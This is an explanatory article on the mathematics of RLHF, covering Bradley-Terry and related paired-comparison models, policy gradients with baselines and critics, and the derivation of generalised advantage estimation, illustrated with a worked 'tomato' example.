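# The mathematics of RLHF: Bradley-Terry preference models, generalised advantage estimation and the PPO clipped objective

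## The RLHF pipeline and its notation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare the model's answers, and a second network learns from those comparisons to score any answer. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT in early 2022 and for ChatGPT later that year.

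A language model handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each point gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining sets these probabilities to match text from the web, but a good match does not guarantee a useful answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which two models continue the text "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had only been pretrained, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through RLHF and related training, gave the name and the dates of office and stopped.

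### Three stages

The standard outline comes from the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them by next-token prediction, as in pretraining, on about 13,000 prompts. Imitation is limited because good demonstrations are expensive and qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to copy, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Most people also find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

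In the next stage, the InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. To build the reward model, r_φ(x,y), the team removed the last layer of the fine-tuned model and trained the network to output one number for a prompt x and a response y. The training uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores.

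In the reinforcement-learning stage, the language model writes answers to about 31,000 further prompts without human labels. The reward model scores each answer, and the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm makes the tokens of good answers more probable and those of bad answers less probable. A penalty keeps the model close to its fine-tuned starting point. Developers can repeat the last two stages with new comparisons, and Meta documented five such rounds for Llama 2.

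Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to the original GPT-3's in 85 ± 3% of comparisons. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These results reflect the whole pipeline, but the supervised model alone ranked between GPT-3 and the PPO models, so the later stages contributed to the improvement. Labellers who had supplied no training data ranked the models similarly.

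### Text generation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning describes an agent that meets a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and passes to a new state. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, spell out how text generation fits this scheme. The state s_t is the prompt together with the tokens written so far, (x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}). The action a_t is the next token, y_t. The new state is the old text with that token on the end, so the transition involves no chance at all. An episode is one response, and it finishes at a special end-of-text token. The policy π(a_t | s_t) is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over the next token. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

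π(y | x) = π(y_1 | x) · π(y_2 | x, y_1) · … · π(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_{T−1})

A small artificial example will illustrate the definitions. The prompt is "Is a tomato a fruit?", and the model has only four possible replies, each two tokens long. The first token is "Yes" with probability 0.6 and "No" with probability 0.4. After "Yes", the second token is "botanically" or "obviously", with probability 0.5 each. After "No", it is "legally" with probability 0.25 and "never" with probability 0.75.

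| Reply | Probability | Reward r(x,y) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, botanically | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 3 |
| Yes, obviously | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 1 |
| No, legally | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 | 2 |
| No, never | 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 | −2 |

The reward model scores only complete responses, so, ignoring the penalty, every token but the last receives zero reward. Ouyang and colleagues therefore treat the whole response as one action and describe their set-up as a bandit, a problem with a single choice and a single payoff. PPO nonetheless works token by token, and the two views lead to different algorithms.

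### Return, value and advantage

Write R_t for the reward that arrives with token t. (Many papers use r_t for a probability ratio, hence the capital.) The return G_t is the sum of rewards from that token onward:

G_t = R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + … + γ^{T−t}R_T

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. RLHF normally sets it to 1. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 would contribute 0.0066 to the return of a token 500 places earlier, and Lambert sees no principled reason to discount the reward for early tokens when the score applies to the whole answer. Some implementations keep γ slightly below 1 when estimating advantages, to reduce noise. In the tomato example, the reply "No, legally" has R_1 = 0 and R_2 = 2, so with γ = 1 the return is 2 from either token.

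The value function is the average return from a state if the policy carries on as it is, and the action value Q is the same average once the next token is fixed:

V(s_t) = E[G_t | s_t]

Q(s_t, a_t) = E[G_t | s_t, a_t]

After "Yes" the value is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. After "No" it is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−2) = −1. At the prompt, before any token, it is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.8. A real model has far too many possible responses to compute this sum, so PPO trains another network, the critic, to estimate V.

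The advantage is the difference between the two quantities, and it measures how much better a token is than the policy's average choice at that point:

A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t)

"Yes" has an advantage of 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, and "No" has an advantage of −1 − 0.8 = −1.8. After "No", the token "legally" has an advantage of 2 − (−1) = 3. The advantages at any one state sum to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities. For "Yes" and "No", this gives 0.6 × 1.2 − 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.

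### Two measures of distance between policies

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution p from a distribution q is the average, over samples from p, of the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_a p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

The KL divergence of p from q is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the only possible tokens are "Yes" and "No", and training raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.5 to 0.9. The divergence of the new policy from the old is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37, with natural logarithms. In the opposite direction it is about 0.51, so the order matters. The divergence has no upper limit, and is infinite if p gives positive probability to a token that has probability zero under q.

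Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_a |p(a) − q(a)|

In the same example, the total variation distance is ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. It is symmetric, never exceeds 1, and equals the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event. The theory of safe step sizes uses both measures. RLHF penalties use KL, partly because it is convenient for text, where the log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. An average divergence of 0.02 per token therefore adds up to 10 over a response of 500 tokens.

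### Three policies

PPO training uses three versions of the language model at a time. The last column of the table shows the probability that each version gives to "Yes" in the tomato example.

| Symbol | Policy | When it changes | P("Yes") |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_θ | The model in training | At every gradient step | 0.66 |
| π_old | The behaviour policy, which wrote the current batch of responses | Once per batch | 0.60 |
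| π_ref | The reference policy, usually the supervised fine-tuned model | Never during the run | 0.50 |

PPO measures each update by the probability ratio ρ_t = π_θ(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t), here 0.66/0.60 = 1.10. The ratio starts at 1 for each batch and moves away as gradient steps are taken on that batch, which Lambert says typically number one to four. The KL penalty instead compares π_θ with π_ref.

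Swapping π_ref and π_old would produce a different algorithm. If PPO's ratio used π_ref, its value for "Yes" would be 0.66/0.50 = 1.32. PPO stops rewarding movement of the ratio more than ε from 1, and ε is often 0.2, so the objective would give no incentive to raise the probability of "Yes" further, even though the current batch had raised it by only a tenth. A penalty measured against π_old would reset to zero with every new batch. Ten batches that each multiplied a rare token's probability by 1.1 would multiply it by 2.6 in total, with almost no penalty for the cumulative change.

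### What the mathematics has to settle

RLHF turns comparisons between answers into numerical rewards. A labeller says only which answer is better, and labellers disagree. In the InstructGPT project, any two of them agreed about 73% of the time. Liu and colleagues point out that adding the same constant to every reward leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so the rewards have no natural zero.

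The reply "No, legally" earned 2, which is 1.2 above the average of 0.8. An algorithm that credits both tokens with this surplus will make "No" more likely, even though its true advantage is −1.8. *SIPO (2026)* calls this coarse credit a fundamental limitation of methods that score only the outcome. The credit is still right on average over many samples. "No" leads to "never" three times in four, and that reply earns 2.8 less than the average, so the average credit for "No" is 0.25 × 1.2 − 0.75 × 2.8 = −1.8. The credit from any one sample is noisy, however, and the critic is there to reduce this noise, at the risk of adding errors of its own.

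The size of a single update is a separate problem, because advantages go out of date as the policy changes. "No" has an advantage of −1.8 only because the policy usually follows it with "never". Once the policy always follows it with "legally", the value after "No" rises from −1 to 2, the same as after "Yes", and the old advantage is wrong. Samples from π_old are a guide only to policies close to π_old, so each update needs a limit on how far it can move the policy.

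A long run of safe updates can still produce a bad policy. The reward model is estimated from limited data, and a policy that drifts far enough from π_ref can find responses that score well but that people dislike. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly this drift is penalised. At β = 0.5, a response whose log-ratio against π_ref is 10 loses 5 points of reward. How large β should be and which policy the penalised objective favours are theoretical questions.

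### PPO-based RLHF in 2026

RLHF is now one part of a longer post-training sequence that also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. *Relax (2026)* gives unit tests for code and symbolic checkers for mathematics as examples. This training needs no reward model, and so no Bradley-Terry model. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models also switch off the KL penalty.

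The critic has also become less common. It has to be about as large as the policy, which Shen and colleagues estimate roughly doubles memory and computation, and it becomes unstable when rewards are sparse. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic and instead compares several answers to the same prompt. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning (2026)*, a survey, describes PPO with a learned critic as the previously dominant approach and finds that recent work leans towards critic-free methods such as GRPO. The original form of GRPO keeps PPO's probability ratio and clipping, so much of the older mathematics applies to it unchanged. Research on critics continues, and *Start Classifying (2026)* keeps PPO, applies it to checkable rewards and changes only how the critic learns.

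Developers still use learned rewards for tasks where a program can't check the answer. The final training stage of DeepSeek-R1, the model that made verifiable rewards popular, combined them with reward models for general preferences. Several developers have since changed the order of training again. In Lambert's survey of recipes, Kimi K3 draws on nine specialist models and Nemotron 3 Ultra on more than ten. Their developers train the specialists separately, with reinforcement learning as a large part of the work, and then train one final model to reproduce the specialists' abilities.

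## 1927 to 1975: estimating worth from paired comparisons

The statistical model behind RLHF's reward model is about a century old. Psychologists wanted to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the quality of handwriting, and a mathematician wanted to rate chess players who had not all played each other. Both had only comparisons to work from, and both assumed that each item or player has a hidden score and that the gap between two scores determines how often one beats the other.

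### Thurstone's scale for judgements

A person who compares the same two handwriting samples on different days will sometimes give different answers. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure differences in quality. He supposed that each sample's perceived quality varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value r_i, and that the person picks whichever sample seems better at the time. The closer two samples are in quality, the more often the judgement flips, so the proportion of judgements each way gives the distance between them.

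Thurstone defined his scale so that the impressions follow a normal distribution. Let d_1 and d_2 be the standard deviations of the impressions that two samples make, and c the correlation between them. His law is then

r_1 − r_2 = z_12 √(d_1² + d_2² − 2c·d_1·d_2)

where z_12 converts the observed proportion into standard deviations (0.84 for a proportion of 80%). The formula has too many unknowns to solve if every pair has its own correlation, so Thurstone set out five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. In the simplest, Case V, the impressions are uncorrelated and all have the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit:

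r_1 − r_2 = √2 · z_12

A sample that wins 80% of the time is therefore 1.19 units better. The zero of the scale is arbitrary.

Thurstone's theory first described one observer who repeats each comparison many times. To pool the judgements of a group, he had to assume that impressions also follow a normal distribution from person to person. He thought this assumption was safe if the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. RLHF pools judgements in the same way, and labellers who disagree about whether a good answer is brief or thorough would be split like this.

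### Zermelo's chess ratings and their rediscovery

Ernst Zermelo, better known for his work on set theory, proposed what is now called the Bradley-Terry model in a paper usually dated 1929 (English translation in his *Collected Works*, 2013). He objected to ranking chess players by their number of wins. A champion who beats ten weak players scores 10, while the weak players average 4.5 wins each against one another. As the number of weak players grows, the ratio of the champion's score to their average falls towards 2, however great the difference in skill. Counting wins also fails when a tournament stops early and some players have played more games than others.

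Zermelo gave each player a positive strength w_i and assumed that

P(i beats j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j)

Zermelo then chose the strengths that make the observed results as probable as possible, an early use of maximum likelihood. Mark Glickman points out in *Introductory note to 1928 (= 1929)* (2013) that Zermelo simply asserted the formula. He tried the method on the New York tournament of 1924. The winner, the former world champion Emanuel Lasker, wrote to him in appreciation.

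Statisticians overlooked the paper until two mathematicians, John Moon and Leo Moser, drew their attention to it in the mid-1960s, according to David and Edwards (2001), in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*. By then the model had other names attached to it. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had arrived at the same formula independently in 1952, as a way to compare experimental treatments. They advised readers to compare the logarithms of the strengths, which lie on a linear scale, in a passage that *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes. Writing r_i = ln w_i and dividing top and bottom by e^{r_i} gives the logistic form:

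P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^{−u})

The difference between two scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds that one item beats the other.

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, and B to a third answer, C, also 80% of the time. In both cases the odds are 4 to 1, which corresponds to a score gap of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so the scores of A, B and C can be ln 4, 0 and −ln 4, and their strengths 4, 1 and ¼. Score gaps add along a chain of comparisons, so the odds multiply. The odds of A against C are therefore 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, which is also the ratio of their strengths, 4 ÷ ¼. The model predicts that A will beat C 16 times in 17, or 94.1% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

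The Elo chess rating system, which the World Chess Federation adopted in the early 1970s, has a logistic version that uses the same curve. In that version, each 400-point difference in rating multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a player who wins 80% of decisive games against an opponent is 241 points stronger.

### Gumbel noise and normal noise

Both models follow from a random-utility account of choice. Each item has a noisy utility U_i = r_i + η_i, and the person chooses the item whose utility is higher. Suppose the noise terms are independent and normal with standard deviation d. Their difference is also normal, with variance 2d², which gives Thurstone's Case V:

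P(i beats j) = Φ( (r_i − r_j) / (√2·d) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The Bradley-Terry model results if the noise instead follows the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve for which the probability of a value below η is exp(−e^{−η}). To find the probability that i wins, take each possible value u of U_i, multiply its density by the probability that U_j falls below u, and integrate:

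P(i beats j) = ∫ e^{−(u−r_i)} exp(−e^{−(u−r_i)}) · exp(−e^{−(u−r_j)}) du

Substituting q = e^{−u} and w_i = e^{r_i} merges the two double exponentials into one ordinary exponential:

P(i beats j) = ∫₀^∞ w_i e^{−(w_i + w_j)q} dq = w_i / (w_i + w_j)

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces a psychological argument for each kind of noise to work by Thompson and Singh in 1967. The distribution of an impression approaches the normal if the impression is the average of many small stimuli, and for many common stimulus distributions it approaches the Gumbel if the impression is the strongest of them. Comparisons cannot confirm either account directly, because they depend only on the difference between two utilities. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula just by assuming that this difference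 follows a logistic distribution with a scale of 1.

The fixed scale is a restriction because it assumes that people's judgments are equally noisy for every pair. If people judged one pair of answers twice as noisily as another, the same true difference in quality would produce half the gap in scores, because a Bradley-Terry score measures quality in units of the noise.

The choice between the two curves matters less. In the table below, each step is a gap that gives the better item an 80% chance of winning.

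| Steps apart | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone, Case V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 95.4% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 99.96% |

The curves differ mainly in the probability they assign to large upsets. At two steps, it would take about 1,400 comparisons for the difference between their predictions to reach twice the standard error. Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models are usually very similar in practice. The logistic form has simpler algebra.

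### Fitting the scores

Let n_ij be the number of times i beat j, m_ij = n_ij + n_ji the number of comparisons between them, W_i the total wins of i, and P_ij = σ(r_i − r_j). If the comparisons are independent, the log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

ℓ(r) = Σ_{i≠j} n_ij ln σ(r_i − r_j)

Neural reward models later took the negative of this sum as their training loss. The derivative of ln σ(u) is 1 − σ(u), so the gradient is

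∂ℓ/∂r_i = Σ_j [ n_ij(1 − P_ij) − n_ji P_ij ] = W_i − Σ_j m_ij P_ij

This is the item's actual number of wins minus its expected number under the model. At the maximum, the two numbers are equal for every item, which is the condition Zermelo derived.

Suppose 100 people compare A with B and prefer A by 80 to 20, and 100 compare B with C and prefer B by the same margin. With all scores at zero, the model predicts 50 wins for A. A won 80, so its gradient is +30. B won 100 of its 200 comparisons, as predicted, so its gradient is zero. C won 20 rather than the predicted 50, so its gradient is −30. The scores of A and C move apart until they reach ln 4 and −ln 4, where all three gradients are zero.

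Once the schedule of comparisons is fixed, the results affect the gradient only through each item's total wins, regardless of which opponents it beat. Hamilton and colleagues show conversely that if total wins carry all the information about the scores, the model must be Bradley-Terry. They also give a maximum-entropy argument, which Henery published in 1986 and Joe in 1988. Of all the probabilities that reproduce each item's total wins, the Bradley-Terry probabilities have the highest entropy, so they assume the least beyond those totals.

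To see that ℓ is concave, move the scores in any direction h = (h_1, …, h_n). The second derivative along that direction is

−Σ_{i<j} m_ij P_ij (1 − P_ij)(h_i − h_j)²

No term in the sum can be negative, so the curvature is never positive. The likelihood has no false peaks in which an algorithm could get stuck. (This holds for the scores themselves. A neural network computes its scores from millions of weights, and the likelihood need not be concave in those.)

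The curvature is zero only if h_i = h_j for every pair that people have compared. When comparisons link all the items, directly or through a chain, the only such direction raises every score equally, which changes no prediction. In the ratio form, this shift multiplies every strength by the same constant.

The analyst therefore has to fix the zero by convention. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) makes the strengths sum to 1, while Glickman describes a common alternative, making the scores sum to zero, as ln 4, 0 and −ln 4 do. In RLHF, labellers normally compare only answers to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own arbitrary constant. The comparisons alone don't show whether a good answer to one prompt deserves a higher score than a good answer to another.

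Zermelo also supplied an algorithm. It starts from any positive strengths and repeatedly replaces each one by

w_i ← W_i / Σ_j [ m_ij / (w_i + w_j) ]

In the example, if every strength starts at 1, A's strength is 1.6 times B's after one round and 2.8 times after three, and the ratio eventually approaches 4. Bradley and Terry described the same procedure. It converges slowly, and Glickman recommends treating the problem as a logistic regression, for which much faster methods exist.

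Zermelo handled draws by counting every game twice, so that a draw became one win for each player. The same method would work when labellers cannot choose between two answers, but Glickman warns that doubling the sample makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

### When no finite estimate exists

A concave function can keep rising without ever reaching a maximum. Suppose the only data are ten comparisons between A and B, and A wins them all. The log-likelihood is 10 ln σ(r_A − r_B), which equals −3.13 when the gap r_A − r_B is 1, −0.49 when it is 3 and −0.07 when it is 5. It approaches zero as the gap grows, but the gradient with respect to r_A, 10(1 − P_AB), is positive at every finite gap, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. If A had lost one of the ten comparisons, the best-fitting gap would be ln 9 ≈ 2.2.

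Zermelo encountered the same problem in the opposite case, where a player loses every game. That player receives a strength of zero, which corresponds to a score of minus infinity. Zermelo thought this only seemed paradoxical, since no player, however weak, could have done worse.

The estimates for whole groups of items can also diverge. Lester Ford stated the condition that prevents this in 1957: however one divides the items into two non-empty groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. Equivalently, if one draws an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, it must be possible to follow the arrows from any item to any other. The A, B and C data meet this condition, although nobody compared A with C, because B beat A 20 times and C beat B 20 times.

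When the condition holds, a finite maximum exists and is unique up to the added constant. Ford apparently did not know that Zermelo had already proved this. Zermelo had also shown how to divide a tournament that fails the condition into smaller ones that satisfy it. Scores are then finite within each smaller tournament. The gap between two smaller tournaments is infinite if all the wins between them went one way, and undetermined if they played no games against each other.

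Glickman notes that Bayesian methods avoid this problem. They start from a prior distribution that makes extreme scores improbable, so even an undefeated item gets a finite score. The problem matters in practice for RLHF, because the top answer in a strict ranking never loses, and the ranking therefore fails Ford's condition. If every answer had a separate score, one such ranking would not give finite estimates. But a reward model computes all its scores with a single network, so comparisons on other prompts also constrain them.

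### What the model rules out

In the A, B and C example, the Bradley-Terry model requires the chance that A beats C to be 94.1% if A beats B and B beats C each 80% of the time. Stochastic transitivity is a family of weaker conditions that require only some consistency between the three probabilities.

| Assumption | Rule | A over C in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | If P_AB and P_BC are at least ½, so is P_AC | At least 50% |
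| Strong stochastic transitivity | P_AC is then at least the larger of P_AB and P_BC | At least 80% |
| Thurstone, Case V | Gaps in standard deviations add | 95.4% |
| Bradley-Terry | Odds multiply | 94.1% |

Thurstone's Case V and the Bradley-Terry model both satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, as does any model in which the probability of winning rises with the difference between two scores.

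When the data break the rule, fitting the model spreads the error over every pair. Suppose people compare each pair 100 times, and A beats B 80 times, B beats C 80 times, but A beats C only 60 times. The fitted probabilities are 64%, 64% and 76%, so all three are wrong by 16 percentage points. The fit is worse when the preferences form a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80 times in 100, every item has 100 wins and all the scores are equal. The model then predicts 50% for each pair, as it would if people had no preferences.

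Cycles can still turn up by chance in data that fit the model perfectly. With scores of ln 4, 0 and −ln 4 and one comparison per pair, the results "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" have a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 1/17, or 3.8%. The opposite cycle has the same probability. This equality is general:

P_AB · P_BC · P_CA = P_AC · P_CB · P_BA

Hamilton and colleagues trace the rule, in the equivalent form that odds multiply, to I. J. Good in 1955. If it holds for every three items, and no probability is 0 or 1, then there are Bradley-Terry scores that fit the probabilities. The rule can therefore be used to test the model, and RLHF researchers later found evidence that people's preferences can violate it.

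### From pairs to sets and rankings

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce extended the model in 1959 to choices among any number of options. His choice axiom concerns a full set of options T and a smaller set S within it:

P_S(i) = P_T(i) / Σ_{k∈S} P_T(k)

Removing some options rescales the probabilities of the rest but doesn't change their relative odds. Setting w_i = P_T(i) turns the axiom into P_S(i) = w_i / Σ_{k∈S} w_k, which is the Bradley-Terry formula when S has two options. In terms of scores r_i = log w_i, the probability is e^{r_i} / Σ_{k∈S} e^{r_k}. This is the softmax function, which language models use to turn raw outputs into token probabilities.

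The strengths of A, B and C are in the ratio 16 : 4 : 1, so people offered all three would choose A with probability 16/21, or 76%, B with probability 19% and C with probability 5%. Without C, A's share rises to 16/20, the original 80%.

Luce expected the axiom to hold for simple choices but was less confident about complex ones, in which people first narrow the options down to a category. The axiom can fail when two options are nearly identical. If a person is offered A, a close copy of A, and B, the formula gives B a share of 4/36, or 11%, but someone who regards A and its copy as one option would still choose B 20% of the time.

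Robin Plackett's model of 1975 treats a ranking as a series of such choices. The judge picks the best item from the whole set, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

P(A, then B, then C) = w_A / (w_A + w_B + w_C) × w_B / (w_B + w_C) = 16/21 × 4/5 ≈ 61%

The three rankings that put A above B have a total probability of 80%, which matches the pairwise model. Adding independent Gumbel noise to each score once and sorting the results gives the same probabilities.

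Under Plackett's model, the probability of a ranking of nine answers is the product of the probabilities of eight successive choices. The InstructGPT team instead applied the Bradley-Terry formula to each of the 36 pairs, which gives a different likelihood. Independent pairwise comparisons of A, B and C would produce a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse) with probability 7.5%, although a ranking can never contain one.

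## 1992 to 2016: policy gradients and generalised advantage estimation

A reward model can score any response, but backpropagation from that score cannot reach the language model's weights, because the model samples its tokens at random. A small change in the weights alters the probabilities of the tokens, not the text already sampled. Policy-gradient methods therefore differentiate these probabilities instead. PPO uses generalised advantage estimation (GAE) to decide how much credit each token should get.

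### The log-derivative trick

The goal is to raise the expected reward over the responses to a prompt:

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) r(x,y)

Only the probabilities depend on the weights θ, so the gradient is Σ_y ∇π_θ(y | x) r(x,y). There are far too many responses to add up, and this sum is not an average that sampling could estimate. But the derivative of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π / π, so ∇π can be replaced by π ∇log π:

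∇J = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) r(x,y) ∇log π_θ(y | x) = E[ r(x,y) ∇log π_θ(y | x) ]

This is an average over the policy's own responses, so a batch of samples gives an unbiased estimate of it. The algorithm needs only the reward's value, not its derivative. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so each token contributes a term r(x,y) ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t).

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved the result for networks of randomly firing units and named the resulting algorithms REINFORCE. The proof also covers episodes with a single reward at the end, as in RLHF.

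In the tomato example, suppose that one weight u controls the first token, with P("Yes") = σ(u) = 0.6, and that the second-token probabilities are fixed. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to u is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for "Yes" and −0.6 for "No".

| Reply | Probability | Reward | Derivative of log-probability | Product of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, botanically | 0.30 | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
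| Yes, obviously | 0.30 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| No, legally | 0.10 | 2 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| No, never | 0.30 | −2 | −0.6 | 1.2 |

The probability-weighted average of the last column is 0.72. Direct differentiation gives the same value. If p is the probability of "Yes", the expected reward is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1. Since dp/du = p(1 − p) = 0.24, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to u is 3 × 0.24 = 0.72.

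### Subtracting a baseline

Any number b can be subtracted from the reward without changing the expected gradient, provided that b does not depend on the token being chosen. The proof takes one line:

E[ b ∇log π_θ(a | s) ] = b Σ_a π_θ(a | s) · ∇π_θ(a | s) / π_θ(a | s) = b ∇ Σ_a π_θ(a | s) = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so their gradients sum to zero. In the example, 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × (−0.6) = 0. The baseline may depend on the prompt and on earlier tokens, but the proof fails if it depends on the current one. Subtracting each reply's own reward, for instance, would make every estimate zero. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a value function used as the baseline should come from a frozen version of the policy, so that it is treated as a constant during the update.

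Subtracting a baseline can greatly reduce the variance. The Bradley-Terry model determines the rewards for each prompt only up to an additive constant, so a reward model could just as well have given the four replies 13, 11, 12 and 8. The expected gradient would still be 0.72, but the variance of a one-sample estimate would rise from 0.54 to 25.5. Every reward would be positive, so even the worst reply, "No, never", would push up the probability of its own first token. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the gradient would take about 4,900 responses. Subtracting the mean reward of 10.8 lowers the variance to 0.61, so about 120 responses are enough.

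Williams described a unit with two possible outputs that both earn positive rewards. Without a baseline, the unit's weight follows a biased random walk and can settle on the worse output. A baseline anywhere between the two rewards makes every update favour the better one.

The mean reward is not always the best baseline. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) derives the constant that minimises the variance:

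b* = E[ r ‖∇log π‖² ] / E[ ‖∇log π‖² ]

The minimum-variance baseline is an average reward that gives more weight to responses with large gradients. For the original tomato rewards it is 0.2, compared with a mean of 0.8, and it lowers the variance only to 0.53. The mean does slightly worse here than no baseline, because the original rewards already lie close to zero. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver, 2013) showed that the best constant baseline approaches the long-term average reward as the bias from discounting goes to zero. Williams mentioned simulations by Peter Dayan in which the minimum-variance baseline gave only slightly faster learning than the mean.

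### Why a critic helps, and what it costs

A constant baseline does not reduce the noise from other tokens. Suppose that each of 500 tokens independently adds a random amount with variance 1 to the final reward. The reward then has variance 500, and each token contributes only 1 of that. REINFORCE multiplies every token's gradient by the full reward, so the other 499 contributions act as noise. Williams found the version with a single final reward especially slow, and attributed this to the way it spreads credit uniformly over all past steps.

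If rewards arrive throughout an episode, part of the noise is easy to remove. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so the return G_t can replace the total reward. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) compares upper bounds on the variance of REINFORCE, which uses the total reward, and of the method that uses G_t. As episodes get longer, the REINFORCE bound grows without limit, while the G_t bound stays finite. However, the G_t bound has (1 − γ)³ in its denominator, so it is uninformative when γ = 1. Using G_t also doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end, because there are no earlier rewards to ignore.

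A critic can also remove the noise that later tokens add. In the tomato example, a critic with accurate values can give "Yes" and "No" their true advantages, 1.2 and −1.8, before the model samples the second token. The expected gradient is still 0.72, and the variance falls from 0.61 to 0.09.

In practice, though, a critic's estimates contain errors. If the critic put the value after "No" at 3 instead of −1, the estimated advantage of "No" would be 3 − 0.8 = 2.2, and the expected gradient would be 0.6 × 1.2 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 2.2 × (−0.6) = −0.24. Training would then make "No" more likely, and collecting more samples would not help. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, regard bias as more harmful than variance because a biased algorithm can converge to a solution that is not even a local optimum, even with unlimited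 data.

### Deriving the GAE formula

GAE lets the user choose a point between trusting the critic and waiting for the reward. It starts from the temporal-difference residual, in which V is the critic's estimate and may be wrong:

δ_t = R_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

The residual is the change in the critic's prediction after one more token, plus any reward that came with the token. It estimates the advantage from a single step. Adding the next residual, discounted by γ, gives an estimate from two steps:

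δ_t + γδ_{t+1} = R_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) + γR_{t+1} + γ²V(s_{t+2}) − γV(s_{t+1})

The two terms in V(s_{t+1}) cancel. The same thing happens each time another residual is added, so the sum telescopes, and the k-step estimator is

A_t^(k) = Σ_{l=0}^{k−1} γ^l δ_{t+l} = R_t + γR_{t+1} + … + γ^{k−1}R_{t+k−1} + γ^k V(s_{t+k}) − V(s_t)

The k-step advantage estimate uses k observed rewards, then bootstraps, using the critic's value V(s_{t+k}) to estimate the remaining return. The last term, −V(s_t), is a baseline and causes no bias, but errors in V(s_{t+k}) can. If γ is below 1, discounting shrinks the V(s_{t+k}) term as k grows. With γ = 1 it does not shrink, but it disappears once k reaches the end of the response, where the value is zero, leaving the observed return minus V(s_t).

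Schulman and colleagues take an exponentially weighted average of all these estimators:

A_t^GAE = (1 − λ) ( A_t^(1) + λA_t^(2) + λ²A_t^(3) + … )

For λ below 1, the weights 1 − λ, (1 − λ)λ, (1 − λ)λ² and so on sum to 1. To simplify the average, count how often each residual appears. δ_t is in every estimator, so its coefficient is (1 − λ)(1 + λ + λ² + …) = 1. δ_{t+1} is missing from the first estimator and carries a factor γ in the others, so its coefficient is γ(1 − λ)(λ + λ² + …) = γλ. For δ_{t+2} it is (γλ)², and the pattern continues:

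A_t^GAE = Σ_{l≥0} (γλ)^l δ_{t+l}

Setting λ = 0 leaves only δ_t. Setting λ = 1 gives the full return minus V(s_t).

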